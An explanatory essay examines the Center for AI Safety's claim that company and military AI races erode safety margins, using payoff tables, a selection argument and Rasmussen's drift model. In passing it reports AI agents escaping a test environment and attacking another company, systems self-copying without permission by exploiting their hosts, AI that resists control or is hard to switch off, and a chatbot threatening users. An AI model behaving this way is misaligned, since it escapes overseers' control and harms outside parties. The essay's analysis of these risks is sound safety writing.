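# The Center for AI Safety's claim that competitive AI races erode safety margins

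## Who argues that AI races wear down safety, and what do the terms mean?

The Center for AI Safety is a non-profit organisation in San Francisco that studies large-scale risks from artificial intelligence. One of its main claims is that companies and states racing to build AI will weaken their safety precautions, even where the people in charge are careful and would rather keep them. Some of its work also borrows a related idea from engineers who study industrial accidents, that an organisation under pressure can move towards disaster through many small, sensible-looking changes without its members noticing. It isn't obvious whether these are two theories or two versions of the same one.

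In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had shortened its safety tests before launch. GPT-4 had gone through six months of testing, while testers of the newer o3 model had days, according to The Decoder's account of the story, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The newspaper had spoken to eight people, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), and insiders said the company wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. One tester objected, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

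Executives at such a company may have known that a shorter test might miss something and accepted that risk to avoid launching after a rival. Or perhaps nobody made that choice, and testing shrank a little with each successful launch until a week seemed normal. The press accounts of o3 fit the first explanation better, since insiders named the rivals and at least one tester clearly saw a danger. But a tester's alarm is weak evidence of what the managers who set the schedule had come to regard as normal, and both explanations could be true of the same company.

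The stakes have grown since then. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had begun to release GPT-6 Astra, the first model the company itself rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk. Weeks earlier, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had broken out of a testing environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI said it paused some training in response, so a developer in a race can at least sometimes stop.

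### The Center and its three texts

The Center for AI Safety was founded in 2022. According to its *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*, it does safety research, works to expand the field of safety researchers, and campaigns for safety standards. It became widely known in May 2023 for a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI professors and the heads of major AI companies signed it.

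Its director, Dan Hendrycks, comes from machine learning, the branch of computer science that trains systems on data. According to MATS's *Dan Hendrycks*, a profile from a training programme for safety researchers, his contributions include MMLU, a standard test of what language models know, and he advises Scale AI and xAI. xAI is one of the rivals that OpenAI's insiders named. He has advised it since 2023 for a symbolic salary of one dollar and no equity, according to SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025).

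Most of the argument appears in three texts. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) wrote *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* under their university affiliations, for people who build AI systems. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of permanently curtailing humanity's potential. A year later, at the Center, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) wrote *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* for the general public. Hendrycks's textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, gives the fullest treatment. It went online in 2024, and the print edition is dated 2025. Its first chapter reproduces much of the *Overview* almost word for word, so the two are not independent sources where they agree.

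The machine-learning researchers Hendrycks and Mazeika thought that writing on AI risk relied on "inchoate hazard analysis", in which people imagined how things might go wrong but had no common method for doing so. They turned to the engineering of chemical plants and aircraft because such industries had run dangerous and complicated systems for decades and already had concepts they could use.

Hendrycks and Mazeika had a second reason, which matters more for the subject of races. Older accident analysis starts from a failure and traces a chain of events back to a "root cause". Anyone who judges AI safety research that way will ask which failure each project prevents. Hendrycks and Mazeika objected that this leaves out indirect influences, such as staff attitudes, the size of the safety team or the cost of adding a safety feature. Their list of such influences includes productivity pressures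 and competition pressures, which they said can lead teams to cut corners, ignore troubling signs or "race to the bottom". They also counted competitive pressures that undervalue safety among the risks of operating a system inside one organisation, and an AI arms race among the risks to society as a whole.

Hendrycks warns against applying the safety methods of rockets or power plants directly to AI, because the technologies differ too much. He does want to use safety engineering's way of looking at people, machines and institutions together.

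### Four sources of catastrophe

Hendrycks and colleagues divide catastrophic AI risks into four types by cause. In *malicious use*, the cause is intentional, as when terrorists use AI to make a deadly pathogen. In an *AI race*, the cause is "environmental/structural", meaning that the conditions companies and governments work in push them to deploy unsafe systems or cede control to AIs, although this is in no one's interest. In *organisational risk*, the cause is accidental, as when a developer leaks a dangerous model or introduces a bug that nobody catches in time. In *rogue AI*, the cause is internal, because the system itself pursues goals that its makers did not intend and may resist their attempts to control it.

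A shortened safety test doesn't fit neatly into this scheme, as the paper's own fictional story "Weak Safety Culture" shows. A company's chief risk officer warns that the next model could help criminals hack into critical systems. The other executives are unworried, and one remarks that competitors have done much less. The officer gives in, the company releases the model, and a novice hacker uses it to get surprisingly far into a bank's network. The company patches that vulnerability. When the officer asks to delay the next, larger model, the chief executive answers that the last warning came to nothing. The officer resigns, a more agreeable successor approves the release, and terrorists use the new model to steal nuclear and biological secrets.

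Hendrycks and colleagues classify this story as an example of organisational risk. The executives in it compare their efforts with those of less careful competitors to make their own look generous, but nobody says that the company will lose its market if it waits. Each escape also makes the next warning easier to dismiss. A reader could call this a race, a gradual decline in safety, or both.

The textbook covers AI races mainly in its chapter on collective action problems, which uses game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices. It covers organisational risk mainly in its chapter on safety engineering. *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, the Center for AI Safety's post launching the book, describes this matching of risks to chapters as imperfect because many of the ideas cut across the divisions.

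### Margins, layers and pressures

Every hazardous activity has a limit, called the *safety boundary*, beyond which ordinary work can turn into an accident. The *safety margin* is the distance between that boundary and the way people actually run the system. On a bridge that can bear forty tonnes, a ten-tonne lorry has a wide margin and a thirty-nine-tonne lorry has almost none, though both get across. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, based his account of drift on a similar picture.

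An AI system's safety limit isn't known in advance, and testing is one of the few ways to find it. A company that tests less may therefore move closer to the limit and also become worse at judging how close it is. The length of a test is only a rough guide to how much a team learns from it, because a team with better tools might learn in a week what once took months.

Companies usually protect a system with several layers of precautions, so that one can fail without causing an accident. This is called *defence in depth*. An AI developer might train a model to refuse harmful requests, have outsiders attack it before release, and monitor its use afterwards. Hendrycks's rule of thumb is that an extra layer often removes about 90% of the remaining risk. By that rule, one layer lets through one dangerous event in ten, and three layers let through one in a thousand.

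Suppose a developer with three layers drops one. Accidents become ten times as likely, but the remaining two layers still stop 99 of every 100 dangerous events, so the staff may see no difference for months. The developer could lose much of its safety margin without noticing. This arithmetic assumes that the layers fail independently, and Hendrycks cautions that layers can interact in unexpected ways. A rushed launch could make them fail together, because the same deadline can leave less time for the outside tests, the internal review and the preparations for monitoring.

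*Competitive pressure* is the disadvantage an actor expects from being slower or more careful than a rival. *Production pressure* is pressure inside an organisation to meet schedules, budgets or output targets, and it can exist without any rival. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. By then the space race with the Soviet Union had largely faded, but NASA's culture put the pace of launches ahead of safety. In an AI company the two pressures will often occur together. The distinction still matters because ending the race would not remove a deadline that would exist without the rival.

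A *structural cause* lies in the incentives and relations between actors rather than in any single actor's intention or mistake. Hendrycks gives the example of a crowded event where guests keep spilling their drinks. The organiser could ask last year's clumsy guests to be more careful, but would do better to hire a bigger room or invite fewer people, because crowding makes collisions likely whoever attends. The claim about AI races follows the same reasoning, since a company with more cautious people in charge would still face pressure from its rivals.

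### Two firms and a payoff table

Unlike the guests at the crowded party, who gain nothing by bumping into each other, each competitor in a race gains something from the behaviour that harms the group. This makes the race a *collective action problem*, a situation in which choices that are rational for each actor leave all of them worse off. Hendrycks mostly uses the term for larger groups, and builds up to it from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two suspects must each decide whether to betray the other. His numbers for the suspects' prison terms can also represent the payoffs for two AI firms deciding how thoroughly to test. In each cell, the first number is Firm A's payoff and the second is Firm B's.

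| | Firm B tests fully | Firm B cuts its tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A tests fully** | −1, −1 | −8, 0 |
| **Firm A cuts its tests** | 0, −8 | −3, −3 |

Full testing lowers a firm's payoff by 1. If only one firm tests fully, it launches late and loses most of its customers, for a total payoff of −8, while its rival loses nothing. If both cut their tests, neither gets ahead, and the greater risk of an accident lowers each firm's payoff by 3.

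Cutting is what game theorists call a dominant strategy for Firm A, because it gives A a better result whatever Firm B does. If B tests fully, A gets 0 by cutting and −1 by testing. If B cuts, A gets −3 by cutting and −8 by testing. Firm B reasons the same way, so both firms cut and get −3 each, although they would get −1 each if both tested fully. Neither can fix this alone, because a firm that returns to full testing while the other cuts gets −8.

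The particular numbers don't matter much. Suppose each firm gets *a* when both test and *d* when both cut, and when only one tests, the careful firm gets *b* and the hasty one gets *c*. Cutting is dominant whenever *c* > *a* and *d* > *b*, and the firms regret the result whenever *a* > *d*. Competitive pressure can be measured as *d* − *b*, the payoff a firm loses by testing when its rival cuts, which is 5 here.

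Hendrycks adds a penalty of 3 to the prisoners' version of the game, such as a gang's punishment for members who talk to the police. If firms face a fine of 3 for cutting tests, each firm's better choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. A firm that expects its rival to test will test too, since it gets −1 for testing and −3 for cutting, but one that expects its rival to cut will still cut, since it then gets −6 instead of −8. Only a fine above 5 makes full testing the better choice whatever the rival does.

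This doesn't prove that real AI firms face such payoffs. If its own accident would hurt a company more than losing customers to a rival, *d* falls below *b*, and the careful firm does best to stay careful. The table also depends on both firms knowing that they are cutting tests and having a fair idea of the possible consequences. A company that had stopped noticing the risk would misjudge the payoffs or wouldn't think of itself as making a choice at all.

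Hendrycks and colleagues regard a failure by the rivals to act together and end their races as "the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe", meaning extinction or some other disaster from which humanity could not recover. Hendrycks repeats the sentence in the textbook. The group thus ranks races above terrorists, accidents and rogue machines, but they present this as their view and give no probability. They also think the four sources make one another worse, so a race could be the main cause of a catastrophe in which a leaked model or an uncontrolled system does the damage.

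If competition is the main cause of shrinking safety margins, improving the safety culture at a single company leaves the largest danger in place, and agreements between rivals matter most. But if margins shrink mainly through production pressure and habit, rivals could agree to slow down and still erode their own precautions.

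## How do company and military races weaken safety, according to the Center?

The Center's Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a company that spends longer on safety will lose customers, and that a military that keeps people in charge of its weapons will lose wars. Decision-makers can see the danger, but they accept it because they expect holding back to be worse. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe both races as a kind of natural selection, which could make AI less safe even if nobody weighed those risks.

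### The company race

The argument about companies has five steps. Hendrycks and colleagues don't number them, and they support some much better than others.

1. The first company to launch gains an advantage over rivals whose products are safer but later. (Assumed, with evidence that executives believe it.)
2. Thorough safety work makes a company slower. (Assumed.)
3. Careful companies therefore lose ground to careless ones. (Argued: this follows if speed pays and care takes time.)
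4. A company that loses ground either fails or begins to act like its rivals. (Argued, with examples of AI companies that changed.)
5. Companies will therefore build very powerful AI before anyone understands how to make it safe. (Argued, on the assumption that safety research won't keep pace.)

The evidence about executives comes from early 2023. In February, Microsoft launched an AI-powered version of its Bing search engine, and chief executive Satya Nadella announced, "A race starts today". Within weeks, the company's chatbot had threatened to harm users. In an internal email, Sam Schillace, a Microsoft technology executive, wrote that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later.

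These remarks show what Microsoft's leaders expected, but not whether a slower launch would have hurt the company. The expectation may be enough for the argument, because executives who overestimate the harm from delay will hurry just as much as executives who judge it correctly. Schillace's reasoning also depends on the mistakes being fixable. Microsoft could correct a chatbot that threatened people and suffer only some embarrassment. A company that reasoned the same way about a model that could help terrorists make a pathogen might not be able to correct its mistake.

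Safety testing slows a company down. This is less true of safety work that improves the product, such as training a model to do what its users ask. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, concedes that developers have some economic incentives to make models safer, but thinks the desire for performance outweighs them. The balance probably differs between precautions. Customers notice at once when an assistant ignores their instructions, but would hardly notice whether its developer had spent a week or six months looking for rare and dangerous abilities. Competition should therefore reduce such testing first.

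The best evidence that companies conform is the history of two AI developers. OpenAI was founded in 2015 as a non-profit so that it would not need to make money, but in 2019 it switched to a "capped-profit" structure to raise the capital to keep up with richer rivals. Some of its safety-minded employees later left and founded Anthropic, which began with safety research and then became convinced of the "necessity of commercialization". Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that Anthropic now adds to the pressure too. This history is good evidence that competition changes how AI companies raise money and what they sell, but weaker evidence about safety margins, since a company can sell products and still test them thoroughly. Hendrycks and colleagues take their examples of fatal failures from other industries, citing the Ford Pinto, Boeing's 737 MAX and the gas leak at Bhopal.

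The Center expects companies to give up control as well as caution. It argues that a company that refuses to replace its workers with cheaper AI will lose to its competitors, like a clothing firm that kept its manual looms. The same pressure applies to AI research. The Center imagines 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person, together doing the work of a million people. A developer in a race would be reluctant to make those copies wait for human reviewers.

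### The military race

The argument about militaries runs along similar lines.

1. AI lets weapons and command systems act faster than people can. (Argued, with examples.)
2. A military that waits for human judgement will lose to one that doesn't. (Assumed.)
3. Each side therefore hands more decisions to machines, although it would prefer that all sides automated less. (Argued from the fear of losing.)
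4. Once both sides have automated their responses, a single false alarm can start a war before people can stop it. (Argued by analogy with a stock-market crash.)

In 2020 an AI agent beat a human F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. In 2014 a leak revealed that the US National Security Agency was developing MonsterMind, a system that would automatically detect and block cyberattacks and might one day strike back without human involvement. The dogfights are good evidence that machines can outpace people in combat, but much weaker evidence that a whole military loses by keeping people in charge, since split-second speed matters less in deciding whether to start a war.

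In a military race, the safety margin is the time people have to think, and it has little to do with product testing. Suppose a missile warning gives a country ten minutes to respond and its officers need six to check whether the warning is real, which leaves four to spare. If the enemy then deploys faster missiles that cut the warning to five minutes, the officers can no longer finish checking, even though their own country hasn't relaxed any rules. A company in a race cuts its own tests, but a military can lose its margin solely because of what its rival does. Handing the response to a machine may then look like the only way to respond in time.

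Hendrycks and colleagues use the case of Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces, to show how much such minutes can matter. On 26 September 1983, Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when the early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched several nuclear missiles. Soviet protocol was to treat this as a real attack and respond with a nuclear counterstrike. Petrov judged the warning a false alarm and ignored it. A rare technical malfunction had caused it.

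Hendrycks and colleagues think that a counterstrike would have been likely if Petrov had passed the warning on, and that an AI in control could have started a nuclear war. Nobody can know this, because Petrov's superiors might have doubted the warning too. The case also fits poorly with the claim that races remove people from decisions. By 1983 the superpowers had been in an arms race for more than three decades, and an officer still had the time and freedom to hesitate.

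Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Flash Crash of 2010 as an example of machines acting too fast for people to intervene. Automated trading programs reacted to one another in a feedback loop that turned ordinary price movements into a collapse, and about a trillion dollars of stock value vanished within minutes. They fear a "flash war", in which one country's system responds to an attack that never happened, the other country's system responds to that, and the exchange is over before anyone has found the original error. Share prices recovered quickly in 2010, but deaths in a flash war could not be undone. The threat of retaliation would not help much either. They quote Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, who observed that "deterrence is a strategy for reducing attacks, not accidents".

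The trading programs show that automated systems can amplify one another's errors, but not that two militaries would connect their weapons in a way that allowed this. That part of the argument depends on what frightened leaders would do. In a fictional story by Hendrycks and colleagues, the generals understand that a malfunction could start a war. They would prefer that every country automate less, but they don't trust their enemies to hold back.

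### A 10% chance of extinction

Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a leader who believes that giving weapons more autonomy carries a 10% chance of losing control over superhuman AI, and that holding back carries a 99% chance of losing a war. They argue that a rational leader may accept a 10% chance of human extinction to avoid near-certain defeat, because people at war often see the war as a struggle for their existence.

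They don't work out the sum, but it is short. Score victory as 1, defeat as 0 and extinction as −*x*. The number *x* then measures how far extinction falls below defeat in the leader's eyes, compared with the distance between defeat and victory. Assume that the side that automates wins unless it loses control, and that losing control means extinction. Automating has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.1*x*. Holding back has an expected value of 0.01, for the 1% chance of winning anyway. The leader prefers to automate when

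0.9 − 0.1*x* > 0.01, which means *x* < 8.9.

A leader who thinks that defeat would mean the death of everyone worth saving will put *x* close to 0 and automate without hesitation. A leader who also counts people in neutral countries and all later generations might put *x* in the thousands and would rather lose the war. Both are rational, so rationality alone doesn't lead anyone to gamble with extinction. To take that gamble, a leader must also think that extinction is less than 9.9 times as bad as losing the war, when each is compared with victory.

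The result depends heavily on the leader's estimate of the danger. If *p* is the chance of losing control and *q* the chance of defeat after holding back, automating is better when *x* < (*q* − *p*)/*p*. With *q* at 99%, a leader who puts *p* at 1% will automate for any *x* below 98, while one who puts *p* at 50% will automate only if *x* is below 0.98. In a race with several contestants, those who most underestimate the danger are therefore the most likely to automate.

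The example also assumes that a country that holds back faces no risk of extinction. But an enemy with a 99% chance of winning has presumably automated its own weapons, and it could lose control of them too. To account for this, suppose that two evenly matched countries each face a separate 10% risk of losing control if they automate, and that either failure would kill everyone. A country that automates alone always wins if it keeps control. Let *x* be 3.

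| | Country B holds back | Country B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country A holds back** | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.3, 0.6 |
| **Country A automates** | 0.6, −0.3 | −0.165, −0.165 |

Each country does better by automating, regardless of what the other does. But when both automate, they give up a safe, even chance of victory and face a 19% chance of extinction. The situation is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma, like the one between the two AI firms.

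The dilemma disappears when *x* is above 4.5. A country then does better to hold back even if its enemy has automated, because automating too would nearly double the danger and the country would win only half of the remaining wars. A leader with an *x* of 8 would automate in the original example but hold back in this one. The original example makes automation look more tempting than it is because it compares nearly certain victory with nearly certain defeat, and when both sides automate, they can't both expect to win.

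Leaders do sometimes run risks of this size. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of nuclear war during the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". This is evidence that rivalry can lead careful people to accept terrible odds, although Kennedy wasn't choosing between two explicit percentages, and a nuclear war wouldn't necessarily have meant extinction.

### The selection argument

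Hendrycks uses evolution to argue that it wouldn't be enough for a few conscientious developers to keep their own AI safe, because less scrupulous developers would build AI systems that spread faster. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection, none of which depends on genes. Individuals must differ from one another (*variation*), later generations must resemble earlier ones (*retention*), and some variants must spread faster than others (*differential fitness*).

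Hendrycks thinks AI meets all three. Many developers build many systems with different abilities. They base each new model on their last successful one and copy their rivals' successes. Some systems spread more widely than others because they are more accurate or cheaper, or because people find them hard to switch off. Hendrycks and colleagues say something similar has already happened on social media. Platforms keep and refine whatever holds people's attention and drop the rest, which leads to a "survival of the most addictive".

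Hendrycks also argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens people's attempts to steer it. He adds that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

"Selfish" here covers any behaviour that helps an AI system to spread at people's expense, whether or not the system intends anything. An AI that does a job well and leaves the former worker unemployed counts as selfish, as would a power loom, so part of the conclusion is less alarming than it sounds. A more worrying example is an AI with the instruction "don't get caught breaking the law", which has more options than one with the instruction "never break the law". If it makes more money, more companies will copy it.

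Hendrycks also argues that competition has eroded safety throughout the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero, a later program, learned chess and other games by playing against itself, but people couldn't easily tell why it chose a move. Large language models then picked up abilities that their developers hadn't planned, and within days of ChatGPT's release users had coaxed it into explaining how to build a bomb.

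Engineers did lose much of their ability to inspect and predict their systems over this period, but it's less clear that competition was the reason. Programs that learn can do things that programs with handwritten rules never could, so even a developer with no rivals would have had good reason to switch. Developers gave up a safety property in exchange for performance, which is consistent with a race but could also have happened without one.

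### Wild and domesticated AI

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Dogs vary, puppies take after their parents, and breeders let some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people killed the aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. They accuse Hendrycks of shifting between two meanings of "natural selection". The minimal definition is enough to show that selection applies to AI, but the expectation of selfishness comes from *blind* selection, in which nobody chooses what gets copied.

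Boudry and Friederich suggest asking who controls the reproduction of AI systems. The systems are domesticated as long as people decide which ones to build, release and withdraw. Selfishness won't appear by default in domesticated systems, but they can still be dangerous, since some people breed fighting dogs and an army could breed lethal machines. Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that the danger would be grave if AI systems went feral, copying themselves and competing for computing power without supervision.

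Hendrycks had already answered this objection in an appendix. He argued that people who choose between AI systems in a competitive market mostly pick whatever keeps them competitive, so nearly all industrial AI development can already count as natural selection. Bryson (2025), in *Engineering and Responsibility*, objects to all biological metaphors for engineered systems because engineers have a kind of responsibility for their work that nobody has for true evolution.

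The effect of competition on safety depends heavily on what the market rewards. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that consumers and regulators help to determine which models people use, copy or ban, so selection could favour safety. Boudry and Friederich cite aviation and nuclear power, which both became much safer over decades of commercial competition. Airlines with poor safety records lose passengers. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, the legal settlements helped to bankrupt it.

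This also counts against the argument about the company race, because here the careless firm lost. But Boeing, one of the Center's own examples, is in the same industry, so competition in aviation evidently doesn't always improve safety. Passengers also hear about crashes, whereas users of an AI system can't see how well its developer tested it. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI can fail in far more ways than a reactor can, and that engineers understand it much less well. Competition is more likely to protect people from faults they can see than from rare disasters that haven't happened yet.

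In 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels joined the dispute. They have argued that even if AI companies select for docility, the people who use and adapt the models may select for other traits, and that "markets can select for time-to-market over safety". Boudry quotes this objection in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* and answers that it still describes breeding, but by many breeders with different tastes, as with medieval crops. Such breeding may well do social harm, as when tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive, but the harm comes from human intentions.

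The Center was originally worried about a market that favours early products over safe ones. Such a market isn't harmless just because people do the choosing, though Boudry may be right that this isn't the way to get a selfish AI.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite Hendrycks in arguing that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because people can judge a very complex AI system only by its outward behaviour and may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that breeders worked this way for thousands of years, choosing dogs by their looks and behaviour without knowing anything about genetics. That is true, but potato breeders sometimes produced poisonous potatoes, as Boudry and Friederich mention.

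The two sides also disagree about how close AI is to going feral. Müller and colleagues point to experiments in which current AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or without permission by exploiting weaknesses in the computers they ran on. They accept that this isn't yet a product of evolution, which would take many generations of copies that differ and compete. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) want measurable thresholds so that regulators could tell when a system has become able to evolve.

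### A market in arithmetic

Selection could weaken safety without producing anything selfish or feral. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested how selection affects AI agents that know nothing about the competition they are in. Each run began with 20 agents that used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions an agent receives before its task.

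For 25 rounds, every agent received the same arithmetic problem, involving multiplying five-digit numbers, and earned 100 units of currency for any answer. In one market, agents lost 500 units for a wrong answer. In the other, wrong answers carried no penalty, but agents paid 1 unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. Agents started with 1,000 units. Whenever one went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new agent, whose prompt was a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. They never told the agents about the payments or whether their answers were right.

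In the market that fined mistakes, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the market that charged for tokens, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, and average output shrank from 309 tokens to 160. An agent that wrote 309 tokens per round lost 209 units per round and went bankrupt in the fifth, however good its answers were. By the end, the surviving prompts contained phrases such as "You are a silent calculator". The model gets more sums right when it writes out its working, so selecting for short answers also reduced accuracy.

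In a third version, Pilgrim and colleagues removed two agents at random each round. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, a change that could have been due to chance. Rewording the prompts therefore doesn't explain the collapse in the market that charged for tokens, and if anything it raised accuracy.

The experiment concerned accuracy at arithmetic rather than safety, and few real customers would keep paying for a calculator that is wrong nine times out of ten. It is a better guide to markets where buyers can't check what they are getting, and buyers often can't check safety. It also counters much of the argument about dogs. People designed this market and its agents never escaped human control, but selection still removed a quality that any buyer would want, because the market didn't reward it.

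### Choice and selection

Competition can therefore reduce safety through a knowing choice or through selection. Suppose Firm A tests its models for ten weeks and Firm B for two, and each has half of all users, so the average user's model has had six weeks of testing. Firm B launches earlier and its users quadruple, while Firm A's stay the same. Firm B now has 80% of users, and selection has lowered the average to 3.6 weeks, although neither firm has cut its testing. If Firm A's managers then knowingly cut testing to five weeks to keep up, their choice lowers the average further, to 2.6 weeks.

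The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the general mathematical description of evolution, divides the change in the same way:

change in average testing = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w* × Δ*z*)/*w̄*

Here *z* is a firm's weeks of testing, Δ*z* is the change in *z*, *w* is the factor by which the firm's users multiply, *w̄* is the average of *w*, and E stands for an average. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is negative when firms that test less grow faster, and the covariance part comes to −2.4 weeks in the example. The other part is the average change inside firms, weighted by their growth, and comes to −1 week.

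The two processes would leave different evidence. Managers who knowingly trade safety for speed may leave a record of it, as Schillace did. Selection would show up in market shares, and it could continue even if every manager truthfully reported that their company was as careful as ever. An agreement between both firms not to cut their testing would not prevent selection, because Firm A would keep its ten weeks while Firm B could keep its two weeks and go on growing.

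The equation shows how large the change inside Firm A was, but not why it happened. The managers might have cut five weeks of testing to keep up with Firm B, or the tests might have become a little shorter with each launch, without anyone deciding to halve them.

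## What is Rasmussen's account of drift towards accidents?

Jens Rasmussen argued in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) that people doing their normal work had slowly moved towards what he called the boundary of acceptable performance, and that this migration led to several of the worst industrial accidents of the 1970s and 1980s. Later writers mostly call it drift. An example would be a company whose safety tests got a little shorter with each launch until they took half as long.

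Rasmussen worked on industrial safety for decades at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory. His group began by designing control and safety systems for hazardous plants. When they compared their results with accident records, they realised they also had to study the operators, then the people who planned the operators' work, then the managers, and finally the laws that were supposed to keep managers careful. They learned a lot about each level but still couldn't explain how a whole organisation loses control of a hazard. Improving one part often failed to make the whole safer, because people adapted to the change in unexpected ways.

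Reviews of accidents often attribute 70–80% of them to human error. Rasmussen distrusted such explanations because workers rarely follow rules exactly. People write procedures for one task at a time, but workers have several going at once. Following every rule can disrupt work so much that civil servants can use it as a form of strike. After an accident, investigators can therefore easily find someone who broke a rule by doing what everyone usually did. But if the organisation was already close to the limit of safe operation, some other slip would probably have caused an accident later.

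### Three boundaries

Each way of running a ferry service can be drawn as a point on a map. The points differ in crew size, how full the ship is, time in port and how carefully the ship is checked before departure. Rasmussen draws three boundaries around the workable points. Beyond the boundary of *economic failure*, the service loses too much money to survive. Beyond the boundary of *unacceptable workload*, the crew can't or won't do the work. The boundary of *functionally acceptable performance* is the safety boundary.

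Inside these boundaries people have a lot of freedom, and two pressures shape how they use it. Managers push for efficiency, which moves the service away from economic failure. Workers look for easier ways to do the job, which moves it away from the workload boundary. Together, these pressures therefore tend to push the service towards the remaining boundary, which is safety.

People also vary how they work from day to day. A sailor covers for a sick colleague, or a dock manager tries a new loading order. Rasmussen compares these variations to the random "Brownian movements" of molecules in a gas. People can discover from these variations which ways of working are cheaper or easier, and they tend to keep those.

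Even weak pressure can make a service much more likely to reach its safety boundary. Suppose a service starts 30 steps from the boundary and goes through 300 small changes, each moving it one step closer or further away. If both directions are equally likely, it reaches the boundary at some point in about 8% of cases. If pressure makes 55% of the changes go towards the boundary, that rises to about 60%. An observer who saw only a few changes would struggle to notice the pressure, because 45% of them would still make the service safer.

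This example assumes that the pressure stays the same and that nobody reacts as the boundary gets nearer. But in Rasmussen's diagram, safety campaigns push away from the boundary, and people try to stay inside a perceived boundary some distance short of the real one. He thought campaigns work only while they continue, though, because the pressures of cost and effort don't go away.

The model describes the direction of drift but not its timing. Rasmussen wanted to describe organisations without following each decision, much as a physicist can describe a gas by its pressure and its container without following each molecule. He calls migration "very likely" rather than certain.

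### The Zeebrugge ferry

On 6 March 1987 the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. Waves swept onto the car decks and the ship capsized. The disaster killed 193 people, according to the British government's summary, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*.

The immediate cause was simple, but Rasmussen's map of the accident covers six areas of decision-making: ship design, harbour design, cargo, passengers, scheduling and the running of the ship. The ship was less stable because a shipyard had added heavy equipment, truck companies routinely sent excess loads, and the ferry company let too many passengers on board. Managers had also moved the ship to Zeebrugge, where the berth differed from the one at Calais, so the crew had to dock differently. The crew worked under time pressure and relied on rules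 of thumb that turned out to be unsafe.

Rasmussen argues that people in different parts of the company, each trying to be cost-effective, together created the conditions for the accident. Someone who accepted a few more passengers could have reasoned that the ship had stability to spare, without knowing that the shipyard had already used some of it. An analyst could lay out all these decisions together after the accident, but nobody at the company had that overview at the time.

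However, the company's ferries had left port with open doors at least five times before, according to the ship insurer UK P&I Club's *The Capsizing of the Herald of Free Enterprise*. Managers knew about some of these cases, but the captains of the other ferries didn't. The company's standing orders didn't mention the doors. The Herald's captain followed the same routine as all its earlier captains, and the chief officer reported nothing to him before departure.

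This fits Rasmussen's account of the captain well, but his account of the managers less well, because they had heard about earlier sailings with open doors. Mr Justice Sheen, who led the official inquiry, found a "disease of sloppiness" throughout the company's management and also held three crew members partly responsible, according to the Los Angeles Times' *North Sea Disaster Probe Cites Ferry Line’s ‘Sloppiness’*. Sheen and Rasmussen both look beyond the person who should have closed the doors, but Sheen thought the managers were careless, while Rasmussen describes people doing an ordinary job under pressure. Both could be right, even about the same people.

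The map is also incomplete evidence of drift, because it lists the decisions without measuring how much each one reduced the safety margin or showing that the margin shrank over the years.

### Why layers of protection hide the decay

Rasmussen thought defence in depth makes drift harder to notice. An AI developer that drops one of three layers of protection may see no difference for months, and gradually weakening every layer can be just as hard to notice.

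If a plant has five layers of protection and each stops 90% of the dangerous faults that reach it, 1 in 100,000 faults (0.1⁵) gets through all five. If staff cut corners until each layer stops only 70%, about 1 in 412 (0.3⁵) gets through, which is 243 times as many.

If the plant has 100 dangerous faults a year, it could originally expect one accident every thousand years. It can now expect one about every four years, but it still has a 61% chance of getting through the next two years without one. Managers who judge safety by the accident record might well conclude that the cheaper routine is just as safe.

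Weakening one layer by the same amount also does far more harm late in this process than early on. If one team lets its layer fall to stopping 70% of faults while the other four still stop 90%, an extra 2 faults in 100,000 get through. If the other four have already fallen to 70%, the same decision lets through an extra 162 in 100,000. The team could have the same reasons in both cases, and its own layer would perform the same. This is why Rasmussen says that one person's safety boundary depends on what other people have done to their defences.

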